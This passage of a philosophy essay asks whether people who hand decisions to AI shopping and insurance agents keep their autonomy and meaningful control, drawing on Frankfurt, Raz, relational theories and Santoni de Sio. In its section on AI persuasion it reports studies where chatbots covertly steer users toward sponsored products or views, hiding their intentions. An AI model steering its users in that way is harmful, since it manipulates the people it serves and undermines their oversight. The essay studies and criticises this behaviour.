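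That sum is about whether Ruth is being sensible, but a foolish choice can still be autonomous. On autonomy, Sunstein argues that an institution that makes people choose when they would rather not is overriding their wishes, usually for their own good. He calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". A Chinese regulator would be practising it if it interpreted Clause 6 of the policy on agents to mean that users must personally approve every change of insurer. That might be a good rule, but its defenders couldn't justify it simply as respect for what users want.

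In *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1988), the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that extra options don't always help, because a new option changes things even for people who never take it. The opposing view, as described in Pomona College's class notes *Dworkin on Choice*, is that nobody has to take the extra option, so a person who doesn't want it can't be worse off. One of Dworkin's cases is prenatal testing. Parents once had no say over whether a child was born with Down's syndrome. Once they could test for it and legally end the pregnancy, having the child became a choice, and other people could blame them for it or press them to choose differently.

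Ruth, then, wouldn't necessarily gain from having 40 policies to compare. Comparing them would take time, and if the kitchen flooded, the bad policy would be her own fault. But Dworkin's argument can also be used against the agent, because the agent is itself a new option. When most households have one, insurers can set prices with agents in mind, and someone who still compares policies by hand may start to look careless. A person who was content without an agent could be worse off because other people have them.

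### Three households

Ruth thought it over and decided to use the agent so that she could spend her evenings with her children. Her sister Nell has the same agent but never decided to use it. It came with her phone contract on a free trial and began by suggesting recipes. One day it asked whether it should order the ingredients, and a few updates later it was paying the gas bill.

Their father, Arthur, dislikes the idea of using an agent, but he has one because doing without it would cost him £600 a year out of a small pension. His insurer has closed its phone line and keeps its best prices for offers that expire within two minutes, which only software can catch.

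The three agents do the same work equally well, so any difference in autonomy has to come from the people or their circumstances.

### Frankfurt's addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to crave it. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a lecture handout by Sider, defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as the wish that a particular desire be one's will. (A second-order decision is a decision about who decides.) On this account, people have freedom of the will when they are free to have the will they want.

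Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers soon adopted his theory as a model of autonomy. It is called hierarchical because some desires are about other desires.

Frankfurt illustrated his view with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes that his desire to stop would win. The wanton takes it and doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is glad of his craving. As the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains, Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he approves of the desire he acts on. He would take the drug even if he hated wanting it.

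Ruth does well by this standard. She acts on her wish to be spared the chores, wants that wish to move her, and would cancel if she changed her mind. Nell has no opinion on whether she should run her kitchen for convenience, so here she is like the wanton. If she were asked tomorrow and said she was happy with it, her approval would match her habits, but she would not have brought about the match. Frankfurt calls such a match "only a happy chance", as quoted in class notes from Pomona College.

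Arthur is closer to the unwilling addict, since he resents choosing on the basis of £600. If he stopped resenting it, he would be acting freely in Frankfurt's sense even though his pension and insurer had not changed, which is awkward for a theory of self-government.

A further difficulty is the regress objection. If Ruth's wish for convenience needs the approval of a higher wish, that wish may need approval too, and so on without end. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, distinguishes two replies. Frankfurt and others appeal to the structure of a person's will, while Dworkin and others appeal to the process by which people form their attitudes. Anderson thinks both groups mistakenly treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter, when in practice people claim it for themselves and dispute it with one another. If Nell told Ruth, "You only think you like it," Ruth's autonomy might depend largely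 on whether she had an answer.

Dworkin's theory is less demanding than Frankfurt's. He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's values. He once also required people to identify with the desires they act on, but dropped this requirement partly in response to objections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. On delegation, he held that a patient who wants to do whatever the doctor orders can be as autonomous as one who insists on judging each order for himself.

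By that standard Ruth is clearly autonomous, and Nell probably is, since she could ask herself tomorrow whether she wants the agent. This seems generous to Nell, who has never asked. Dworkin would answer that autonomy is a feature of a whole life, and a person doesn't lose it by failing to reflect on how she buys groceries.

### How the wish came about

A hypnotist could make Ruth love her agent and be glad that she did. Her desires would be perfectly consistent, so nobody could find the problem by looking only at what she wants now. The philosopher John Christman concluded that how a desire developed must also count. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a person is autonomous in having a desire if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. She must also be minimally rational, not be deceiving herself,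 and be free of anything that stops her from reflecting.

The clause about what she *would* have done lets us apply this to Nell, who wasn't paying attention. Someone could show her the free trial that rolled over, the pre-ticked boxes and the update that added the gas bill. Her use of the agent is her own if she doesn't mind, but not if she says she would never have agreed to these things, even if she was pleased with the agent last week. Ruth's use is her own unless her history contains a similar surprise. Arthur did resist, so he isn't autonomous in wanting the agent, if he wants it at all.

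Many habits would fail the test if people looked closely enough at where they came from, so it should allow for some ordinary annoyance. It also relies on Nell to judge what she would have thought a year ago, and living with the agent since then may have changed her judgment.

### The man in the pit

The philosopher Joseph Raz described the autonomous person as part author of his own life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that autonomy requires the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

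He explained "adequate" with two stories. In one, a man trapped in a pit has enough food and can choose when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. In the other, a woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so every decision she makes is about staying alive. Although both make decisions all day, neither is autonomous.

Most of the decisions Ruth has delegated matter little to her autonomy. Choosing between two brands of rice does about as much for it as deciding whether to scratch her ear, so she can hand over hundreds of such decisions and lose very little, provided she still makes the larger ones. Raz would have more reason to worry about an agent that chose her insurance, her pension and her children's activities and left her to choose only the rice.

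Raz also contrasted autonomy with drifting through life without exercising the capacity to choose. Nell has drifted only in how she buys groceries and pays her gas bill. But if the company designed the free trial to trick her, she wasn't independent when she took it up. It would be a stretch to say that Arthur's insurer coerced him, because a higher price isn't a threat. Still, £600 is a lot to him, and he has only one realistic way to insure his house. One case like this hardly ends a man's autonomy. If his bank, his surgery and the council all did the same, his position would be much closer to that of the woman on the island, because the need to avoid losses he couldn't bear would dictate every choice.

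### Hopeless with money

According to Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* (2024), early feminist writers were suspicious of autonomy because it seemed to promote a "masculinist" ideal of a self-sufficient person who owes nothing to anybody. Later feminists kept the ideal of self-government but replaced this picture of the self. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, starts from the fact that people learn to run their own lives from others, who can also prevent them from learning.

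Relational theories of autonomy differ. In the milder versions, good relationships help cause autonomy by giving people the skills and confidence to decide. In the stronger ones, certain relationships are part of what autonomy is, so someone dominated by another person isn't autonomous even if she is content. Mackenzie has emphasised self-trust and self-respect. On this view, a woman who doesn't believe her own judgement counts is not governing herself, even if her desires don't conflict.

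This brings out something in Ruth's case that the other theories could miss. Suppose she hands over the insurance because her husband has told her for years that she is hopeless with money. She endorses using the agent, and she wouldn't object to how she came to want it, because she thinks he is right. A relational theorist would say that she has accepted someone else's low opinion of her and arranged the household's insurance around it. Using the agent won't correct that opinion, because she will never again compare policies herself and discover that she can do it.

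The theory can also support using the agent. If the paperwork fell to Ruth because nobody else in the house would do it, handing it over frees her from an unfair arrangement, though it also means her husband never has to learn to do it.

| Account | Condition | Ruth, who endorses the agent | Nell, who drifted into it | Arthur, who can't afford to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | The desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, and not by luck | Autonomous | Not until she takes a view | Not while he resents his motive |
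| Dworkin | She can reflect on her desires and accept them or try to change them | Autonomous | Autonomous if she could raise the question | Doubtful, as he can reflect but not act on the result |
| Christman | Thinking clearly, she wouldn't have resisted the way the desire formed | Autonomous unless her history holds a surprise | Depends on her reaction to the history | Not autonomous |
| Raz | Mental abilities, adequate options, independence | Autonomous | Autonomous if nobody tricked her and the drift stops at groceries | Autonomous overall, but less so with each service that does the same |
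| Relational | Relationships that support her self-trust and don't dominate her | Autonomous unless others taught her to distrust herself | Depends on whether anyone helped her to question it | Not in this matter, as the insurer sets terms he can't answer |

### Guardians

Ruth, with a few provisos, comes out well on all five accounts. Older critics of convenience would have been harder on her.

Immanuel Kant's essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. Kant blames people for their immaturity when it comes from a lack of resolve and courage rather than intelligence. He writes that it is comfortable to have a book that understands for him, a pastor who has a conscience for him and a doctor who judges his diet for him, and that he need not think as long as he can pay. Ruth similarly pays a company to decide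 what her family eats.

Kant's main concern, however, was religion and public affairs, where he wanted people to be free to argue in print. He accepted help at home, where his servant Martin Lampe woke him at five every morning for decades. He also used "autonomy" more narrowly and strictly than the modern theorists do, to mean obeying a moral law that one's own reason lays down. His criticism is most relevant to the moral choices in Ruth's shopping, such as whether to buy eggs from caged hens.

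In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life, he wrote, needs only the ape-like ability to imitate. Mill imagined machines in human form that built houses, tried legal cases and said prayers, and thought that replacing the men and women of his own day with them would be a considerable loss.

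How much ability people lose by delegating is a question for experiments. Ruth could also answer that she chose her plan of life, in which her children matter most and insurance matters little. Mill would probably accept this about the rice, but he would want to know what else in her week requires judgement.

Mill also thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because the seller gives up his liberty forever in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin argued that the main reason to refuse is to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. He drew from this the narrow principle that interfering with someone for her own good is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for her.

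Ruth can cancel tonight, so her arrangement is very different from a slavery contract. But Mill's argument is a reason to consider how easily she could leave in five years, when the agent holds every password and the only record of what she has claimed for. Part of the reason to respect her decision to delegate is that she will be able to reconsider it.

Alexis de Tocqueville's criticism bears most directly on Sunstein's defence. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described a new, mild despotism in which a vast protective power would supply people's needs, arrange their pleasures and manage their main affairs. It would resemble a parent, but would keep people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. Citizens would console themselves for having a guardian by thinking that they had chosen it. Tocqueville had elections in mind, and thought that choosing a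 master every few years would not stop people from gradually losing the ability to think and act for themselves.

Tocqueville also believed that losing freedom in small matters was more dangerous than losing it in great ones. Sunstein would have Ruth save her attention for important decisions. Tocqueville would reply that making small decisions every day is how she learns to make important ones. Their disagreement is about psychology, so defining autonomy would not settle it. Ruth can at least switch to another company's agent, whereas Tocqueville's guardian was a state with no competitors, but switching would leave her just as out of practice.

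In *The Tyranny of Convenience*, a 2018 *New York Times* essay, the Columbia law professor Tim Wu accepted that convenience has freed people from drudgery but objected to valuing it above everything else. Once people have used a washing machine, he observed, washing clothes by hand seems irrational even if it's cheaper. Convenience changes which options people take seriously, and it favours large companies, because the easiest service to use attracts the most users and can then become easier still. Wu also thought that difficulty is part of what makes an activity worth doing, and he recommended doing some things the slow way.

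Ruth can reasonably say that comparing insurance excesses has never given her life meaning. Wu's account better explains the case of Nell, who accepted a series of small, sensible improvements and can't name the evening when she should have stopped to think.

### No one can decide everything

Defenders of delegation can reply to all four critics that someone who refused ever to rely on others would be less autonomous than Ruth. She would have to test her own drinking water and check the wiring in every hotel, which would leave her no time for anything she cared about. Kant, Mill and Tocqueville all depended on other people to make their clothes and grow their food.

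This is correct, and it shows that autonomy is compatible with a great deal of delegation, but Ruth may still have delegated the wrong things. Relying on her agent also differs from relying on a plumber, because the agent partly decides what she wants.

Raz's theory of authority gives a way to separate good cases of delegation from bad ones. He argued that a person should normally accept another's direction if doing so would help her follow her own reasons better than judging for herself would. He made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, though which matters those are is a large question. Under Raz's test, the agent has to serve reasons that Ruth already has. If she has never worked out what she wants from home insurance, except that it should be cheap, the agent may be filling in her preferences instead of following them.

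### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the story, and the book made "adaptive preferences" a standard topic. These are preferences that have adjusted to what a person can get, without her noticing. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used the idea to explain why very deprived people sometimes report that they are content, and why governments shouldn't take this as proof that all is well.

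Arthur is the family member most likely to have a change of heart. In a year or two he may say that he never liked ringing the insurer anyway. On Frankfurt's account, that change would make his use of the agent free, but on Elster's it could result from his having had no choice.

Ruth could still take the options she has given up, so the fable fits her less well. But suppose she used to go to the market on Saturdays and argue with the fishmonger, and now says she never much cared for it. She may have adapted to her new circumstances, or she may have learned something from trying both ways of shopping. Elster suggested testing this by bringing the old circumstances back. If she merely adapted, her preference will reverse, but if she learned from experience, it should survive.

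Ruth could try a month without the agent. If she is enjoying the fishmonger again by the fourth week, the agent probably caused her indifference. If she is bored and cross, she probably does prefer using the agent, though she might be cross because she is out of practice.

### Whose approval is it?

All five accounts rely at some point on Ruth's own judgement. If the agent influences her values, it helps to produce the approval that is supposed to justify its use, and the philosophers' example of the hypnotist is no longer purely hypothetical. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems influence people's values.

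The best test so far of slow, hidden influence is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

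Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force its users to have.

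This should reassure anyone who worries that an agent could change Ruth's politics without her noticing. The experiment was large, lasted two months and was preregistered. But it concerned one policy on which the participants already had a view, and the chatbot could argue only when the topic came up. Ruth, by contrast, has never had a view on insurance excesses, and her agent handles household purchases every day.

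*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With the search engine, which only gave sponsored books better placement, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, barely more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. With a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61.2 per cent did. Labelling the books "Sponsored" made no significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than one person in ten noticed the steering.

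Choosing one e-book over another doesn't change anyone's values. Still, these people saw the options and made the choice themselves. Ruth's agent can buy the sponsored rice without persuading her of anything. It then treats her purchases as evidence of what she likes, and after a year of eating that rice she may well like it.

Working with an AI system can also change people's political opinions considerably. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports an experiment in which about 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty. Their views shifted towards the AI's, and warning them about the bias, before or afterwards, didn't help. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares current systems with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and others in open argument,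 across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could supply more information faster, and they raised nearly three times as much for charity as the canvassers.

These results suggest that an AI's influence is weak when a subject comes up in passing and strong when a person engages with the subject through the AI. Suppose Ruth has doubts about the new insurance and asks the agent whether it was a good idea. She is reflecting on the arrangement, as Dworkin and Christman would want, but the agent is very persuasive and is itself part of the arrangement, so it could influence whether she approves. None of these experiments tested that situation, but she would do better to ask a broker or Nell.

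Such influence can matter even when it fails. In *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of theories of autonomy, Christman (1988) follows the philosopher Thomas Hill in distinguishing autonomy as a psychological condition from autonomy as a right against other people's attempts to undermine that condition. A company that ran a covert campaign on its customers and shifted their views by 1 point would have violated the right, even though it left the condition almost untouched.

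### What the accounts agree on

Frankfurt, Dworkin, Christman, Raz and the relational theorists all allow that Ruth can govern her life without choosing her own rice. Autonomy doesn't require doing the work oneself, and wanting an easier life is as respectable a motive as most. They also agree that being satisfied, as Nell and the willing addict are, isn't enough for autonomy.

These accounts also come close to agreeing that a person's approval must be able to affect what happens. Frankfurt says the willing addict lacks free will because he would keep taking the drug even if he stopped wanting to want it. Dworkin requires that people be able to change their desires as well as examine them, and Raz requires that they have other worthwhile options. A relational theorist would add that Ruth must believe she is entitled to object. Ruth's contentment therefore counts towards her autonomy only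 if the AI agent would change what it does, or stop, once she was no longer content.

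## When does a person who has delegated still have control?

Ruth can't find out by examining her own mind whether her agent would act differently if her wishes changed, because that depends on how the agent works and on what she could do to change its behaviour. The most detailed theory of this kind of control came from a debate about weapons.

### The fire button

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wrote *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) for diplomats meeting in Geneva that November to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The paper argued that no state would defend a machine that roamed at will killing people, but that putting a person in the process wasn't enough, because the person might simply press a "fire button" whenever a light came on, without any other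 information.

One of Article 36's examples was the sensor-fused shell, a weapon that armies already had. A commander launches the shell over an area, where it searches for a pattern, such as the heat of a vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. The commander chooses the area but not the target, and knows how long the search will last and what the shell responds to. If the area is small and the time is short, the commander can find out whether it contains a school bus, which also has a hot engine. Article 36 counted limits on the search's area and duration as a way of exercising control.

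Critics called the word "meaningful" vague. Article 36 (2016) answered that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states agreed on what control requires, and proposed four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting;
- timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene;
- accountability.

The group also argued that a commander has less control when a weapon operates over a larger area or for longer, because people come and go and the commander's own intentions may change. Ruth's delegation has no end date. She gave her instructions one evening in spring, and her savings, her family's needs and the insurance market may all have changed since.

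The phrase spread quickly. Liu and Xu report in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that by 2014 it was central to UN talks on these weapons, although states still haven't agreed on a definition. In a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, Cottier (2023) proposed making it a legal threshold, so that weapons that choose and kill targets without any meaningful human control could never be lawful. By 2023, philosophers had also applied the phrase to cars.

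### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn the slogan "meaningful human control" into a theory that engineers could use in design. They based it on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

Fischer and Ravizza argued that people are responsible for ordinary actions because they have "guidance control", which depends on how they came to act. The process behind the action must respond to reasons, so that the person would have noticed a strong reason to do something else and acted on it. Severe agoraphobia can prevent this, as when a man sees from his window that somebody in the street needs help and knows he should go, but can't leave the house. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and requires her to see that others may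 judge her for its effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this by counting machines as part of the process. If Ruth acts through her agent, she controls her insurance only if she and the agent together respond to reasons (tracking) and somebody accepts the agent's conduct as their own (tracing).

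### Tracking

"Tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief must vary with the facts to count as knowledge. Suppose a woman is watching Roger Federer close in on victory in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. While she is out, rain stops play, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, which Federer also won. She comes back, sees him serve for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Later he does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

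Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask something similar of machines. A system's behaviour must vary with the relevant facts and with the moral reasons of the relevant people. Let *R* be the fact that Ruth couldn't find more than £300 in an emergency. Her agent tracks *R* if both of these are true:

- if *R* held, the agent would refuse any policy with an excess above £300;
- if *R* didn't hold, the agent would consider such policies.

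An agent that always buys the cheapest policy fails this test, even in a year when the cheapest has an excess of £250. One image classifier appeared to separate wolves from huskies very well, but it relied on snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs contained. Good results are therefore weak evidence of tracking until someone varies the conditions. Ruth could do that in a few minutes by telling the agent that her savings were gone and seeing whether it chose a different policy.

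Tracking also comes in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers must set a threshold for reliability, and they think a care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a shop robot should.

### Near and distant reasons

A person usually has several reasons for the same act. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) considers a self-driving car that steers right. The driver may want this because she intends to leave the motorway, get home, sleep early or do well at work the next day. The paper arranges such reasons on a scale from "proximal" (close to the action) to "distal" (further away and more general). A car could follow every proximal reason and still fail a distal one, for example by getting the driver home fast when she cared more about getting there safely.

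Traffic psychologists had long treated a driver's general plan as one level of control, above manoeuvring and steering. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think a plan alone is not enough for control, because a driver may hold "very loose reins", with her plans carried out through processes she neither understands nor controls.

When Ruth's agent moves the home insurance, her near reasons are that the policy renews on Friday, that cover must not lapse and that cheaper is better. Her distant reasons are that the family should be able to repair the house, stay in it and keep out of debt. Suppose the agent switches her to a policy that costs £90 less, with a £1,000 excess. It has followed all her instructions, but if the kitchen floods, she can't afford the first £1,000 of repairs.

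The failure can also build up over time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a "Secretary Agent" that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. It has a reasonable ground for declining each meeting, such as a slot that has gone or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it refuses are students, whose supervision the leader cares a good deal about. Ruth's agent could similarly add £150 to her excess at each of five renewals to save £20 each time, raising it from £250 to £1,000 without any single increase seeming worth a message.

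Reviewing each action would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, and reviewing the totals afterwards comes too late. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person to write down her distant reasons before the agent starts, in what they call a normative agenda. It covers what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules run out, and when it must stop and ask. The person then reads what the agent did and revises the agenda. Ruth's could fit on a postcard:

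- Buy cover that would let us repair the house and stay in it.
- Never accept an excess above £300.
- Prefer an insurer that pays claims without a fight, even if it costs £50 more.
- Ask me if nothing fits, or if the price rises by a fifth.

The third line is the hardest for software to follow. It is also the most useful, because the agent can use it to work out what she would want in cases she hasn't thought of. The agent could misread it, so this account of control depends on her checking the results now and then.

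### Tracing

Tracking alone would allow a machine that responded well to people's reasons but that nobody understood or answered for. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame her for those effects.

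The term comes from cases like the drunk driver. He may be incapable of responsible action when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink, knowing he would drive. In the same way, Ruth can be responsible for a switch that happened while she was asleep.

One person has to meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. No one has both the knowledge and the responsibility, so no one can fairly answer for the outcome. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see the same pattern in cars when manufacturers know what the driving system can't do and transfer the liability to drivers through terms and conditions.

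Ruth's case could easily go this way. Suppose the agent reads only the summary page of each policy. The company's engineers know this, but under the company's terms, every purchase counts as the customer's own act. Ruth accepts responsibility for the insurance, but she assumes the agent has read the exclusions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent this. Before relying on an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, a pilot should check that it will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency, and its designers should make that check possible. By the same standard, Ruth would have to ask what the agent reads before she turned it on, and the company would have to tell her in a sentence instead of on page 40.

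How much Ruth must understand is open to dispute. In *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), a proposal about scholars who write with AI, tracing means that the scholar understood what the machine produced and endorses it as her own work. Ruth would fail that test because she has never seen her policy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires her to understand the agent and its possible effects, not each thing it does. This suits delegation better, because a person who had to understand and endorse every output would hardly be delegating.

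### Asleep and in control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The researcher Mark Roorda disagrees, arguing that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch have enough control, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require being close in time or place, but they doubt that today's commanders understand such weapons well enough to have it.

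The principle applies well to household agents. Suppose Ruth has written her postcard, tested that the agent follows it, and learned what the agent reads. At three in the morning, the agent moves her to a better policy with an excess of £250. She took no part in the switch, but it reflects her reasons and she can take responsibility for it, so both conditions hold.

Now suppose the agent asks permission for everything. On the bus she gets a message that reads "Renew with a new insurer and save £90?", and she taps yes, as she has for the last 40 messages. On the ten-level scale of automation, she has more control over this agent than over the one that works while she sleeps. But she would have tapped yes to a bad policy too, so, as with the fire button, her tap doesn't give her real control over the decision.

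Keeping a person involved in each decision is still useful when a mistake could be grave and her judgement would help. Liu and Xu recommend that AI should act alone on routine, low-risk tasks, propose actions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support human decisions when it is high. But the risk depends on the person as well as the task. A £1,000 insurance excess that is a nuisance to a household with savings can be a disaster for one without.

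### Deciding to decide again

Tracking and tracing concern how the agent behaves and who answers for it. A second principle concerns the power of the person who delegates. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six prominent sets of AI principles and found that four named autonomy. They observed that patients usually lose autonomy involuntarily, whereas people who adopt AI "willingly" give up some of their decision-making power. They concluded that people should always keep the power to decide which decisions to take, which they called "meta-autonomy" or a "decide-to-delegate" model. Under this model, people may give up a decision when reasons such as efficacy outweigh the loss of control. Floridi and Cowls (2019) restated the principle in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, and UNESCO's clause on ceding control uses very similar terms.

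Under this principle, Ruth may hand over as many first-order decisions as she likes, provided she keeps the second-order ones. Unlike UNESCO's clause, the principle also covers what happens after she delegates. Any delegation should remain "overridable in principle", which Floridi and Cowls describe as "deciding to decide again". Their example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and regain full control of the aircraft.

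But the pilot has much more than a switch. Her instruments show her what the autopilot is doing, and it operates within a set route and height. The aircraft will respond when she takes over, the manual controls work, and she has trained for years to fly without help. Describing a delegation as revocable "in principle" leaves out these conditions. A person needs at least five things to actually be able to revoke one.

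To keep control, a person must know what she has delegated. Floridi and Cowls write that we must base the choice of who decides on knowledge of how AI would act in our place. Ruth doesn't need to know which rice will arrive. She does need to know that delegating "insurance" includes letting the AI answer the insurer's questions about her house, because a wrong answer about the roof could lead the insurer to deny a claim.

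**Limits** protect her between checks. If the agent can spend at most £800 a month and she checks every three months, it can misspend at most 3 × £800 = £2,400 before she can notice. She can reduce that figure by lowering the cap or checking more often. A cap wouldn't prevent the agent from buying a cheap policy with a large excess, so she also needs rules like the £300 maximum.

**Reversibility.** Cancelling the agent doesn't undo what it has done. British buyers of home insurance generally have 14 days to change their minds, and after that leaving may cost money. For actions that can't be undone, the person delegating needs to set a limit in advance or have the agent ask permission first.

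When she turns the agent off, she must have **a practical alternative** for insuring the house. Her father Arthur can also cancel tonight, but he would lose £600 a year. Floridi and colleagues note that the capacity to decide, and to decide again, is unequally distributed across society.

Control depends partly on being able to resume the decision competently. Floridi and colleagues warn that people who delegate in the wrong way may become less able to monitor the system, and that loss of skill in fields like aviation could be dangerous when AI malfunctions. Ruth can rely on a broker's skill without becoming a broker herself, provided she can recognise when she needs to ring one and brokers are still in business.

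These conditions can partly make up for one another. A standing order for the same twelve groceries has such tight limits that Ruth needs almost no knowledge or skill to stay in control of it. To stay in control of the insurance, she needs all five. If she lacks one entirely, the others may help very little.

### "The user keeps the final decision"

Clause 6 of the Chinese policy on agents promises users ultimate decision-making authority, and companies often offer something similar. Ruth could have that authority in each of the following cases.

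| What she lacks | What happens, although the final decision is hers |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The agent changes her policy, and she never learns that there was anything to overrule |
| Limits | The agent signs 30 contracts in a month, and she has time to look at two |
| Reversibility | She rejects the new policy the day after the flood |
| A live alternative | She rejects it in time, and the only other choice is no insurance |
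| Competence | She compares two policies and takes the one the agent listed first |

The formula determines who wins when Ruth and the agent disagree. In most of these cases, she never has the chance to disagree, or she disagrees too late to matter. The formula would be a better promise if it included a duty to tell her about important changes while she could still reverse them.

A person who has delegated doesn't always need the last word at the moment of action to keep control. Floridi and colleagues mention people who restrain themselves in advance, like a dieter who decides beforehand not to buy chocolate, and call this the best form of nudging and the only one that preserves autonomy. Suppose Ruth tends to buy things late at night and regret them. She tells her agent to hold any purchase over £200 until the next day, even if she orders it at midnight to go ahead. The agent will then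 refuse her order, but she has more control over her money than before. She can still change the rule in the morning, so the delegation remains revocable.

### Whose reasons?

The most common complaint about tracking is that it leaves open whose reasons count, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human, and the relevant humans may include designers, legislators and the public. That makes sense for a car, which should obey the speed limit whatever its driver prefers, but less sense for Ruth. An agent that switched her to whichever insurer paid the company the highest commission would closely track human reasons, but they would be the company's. Tracing has the same problem. An engineer who understood the agent and accepted responsibility for it would satisfy the definition, so the agent could be under meaningful human control even if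 Ruth did not control it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also regard control as necessary for good conduct but not as a guarantee of it. They count a weapon as under meaningful human control even when a commander knowingly uses it to carry out an unlawful attack. By the same reasoning, if Ruth told her agent to invent a burglary and it did, the agent would be under her control.

Veluwenkamp (2022) found a further ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because theories of responsibility rely on them. A manipulated person may act on her desires and still miss the facts that matter.

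Suppose Ruth wants the cheapest policy because she thinks the house is safe from flooding, but a new map shows that it isn't. Her motivating reason favours the cheap policy, while the facts favour flood cover. If an agent followed only her stated wish, she would end up with a policy she would reject if she saw the map. But an agent that followed only the facts could buy the cover over her objections, like the Steward, the hypothetical system that always bought what was best and couldn't be overruled. Ruth's control therefore can't consist of normative tracking alone. The obvious solution is for the agent to show her the map and then do as she says, so that she can weigh the facts herself.

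Veluwenkamp also argues that if good reasons are the same for everyone, as many consequentialists believe, a system that tracks them isn't tracking anyone's in particular, so tracking can't identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in a person's agenda belong to her through her roles. The research leader must protect student supervision because she is the students' supervisor, and Ruth must keep the house insured because she owns it and her children live there. This narrows the theory to cases where someone occupies such a role, which covers most households. It doesn't settle what to do when Ruth's husband, who is also a parent and an owner of the house, would rather pay more for a lower excess. Baum and colleagues set aside arrangements with several people in charge.

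### The blameless bystander

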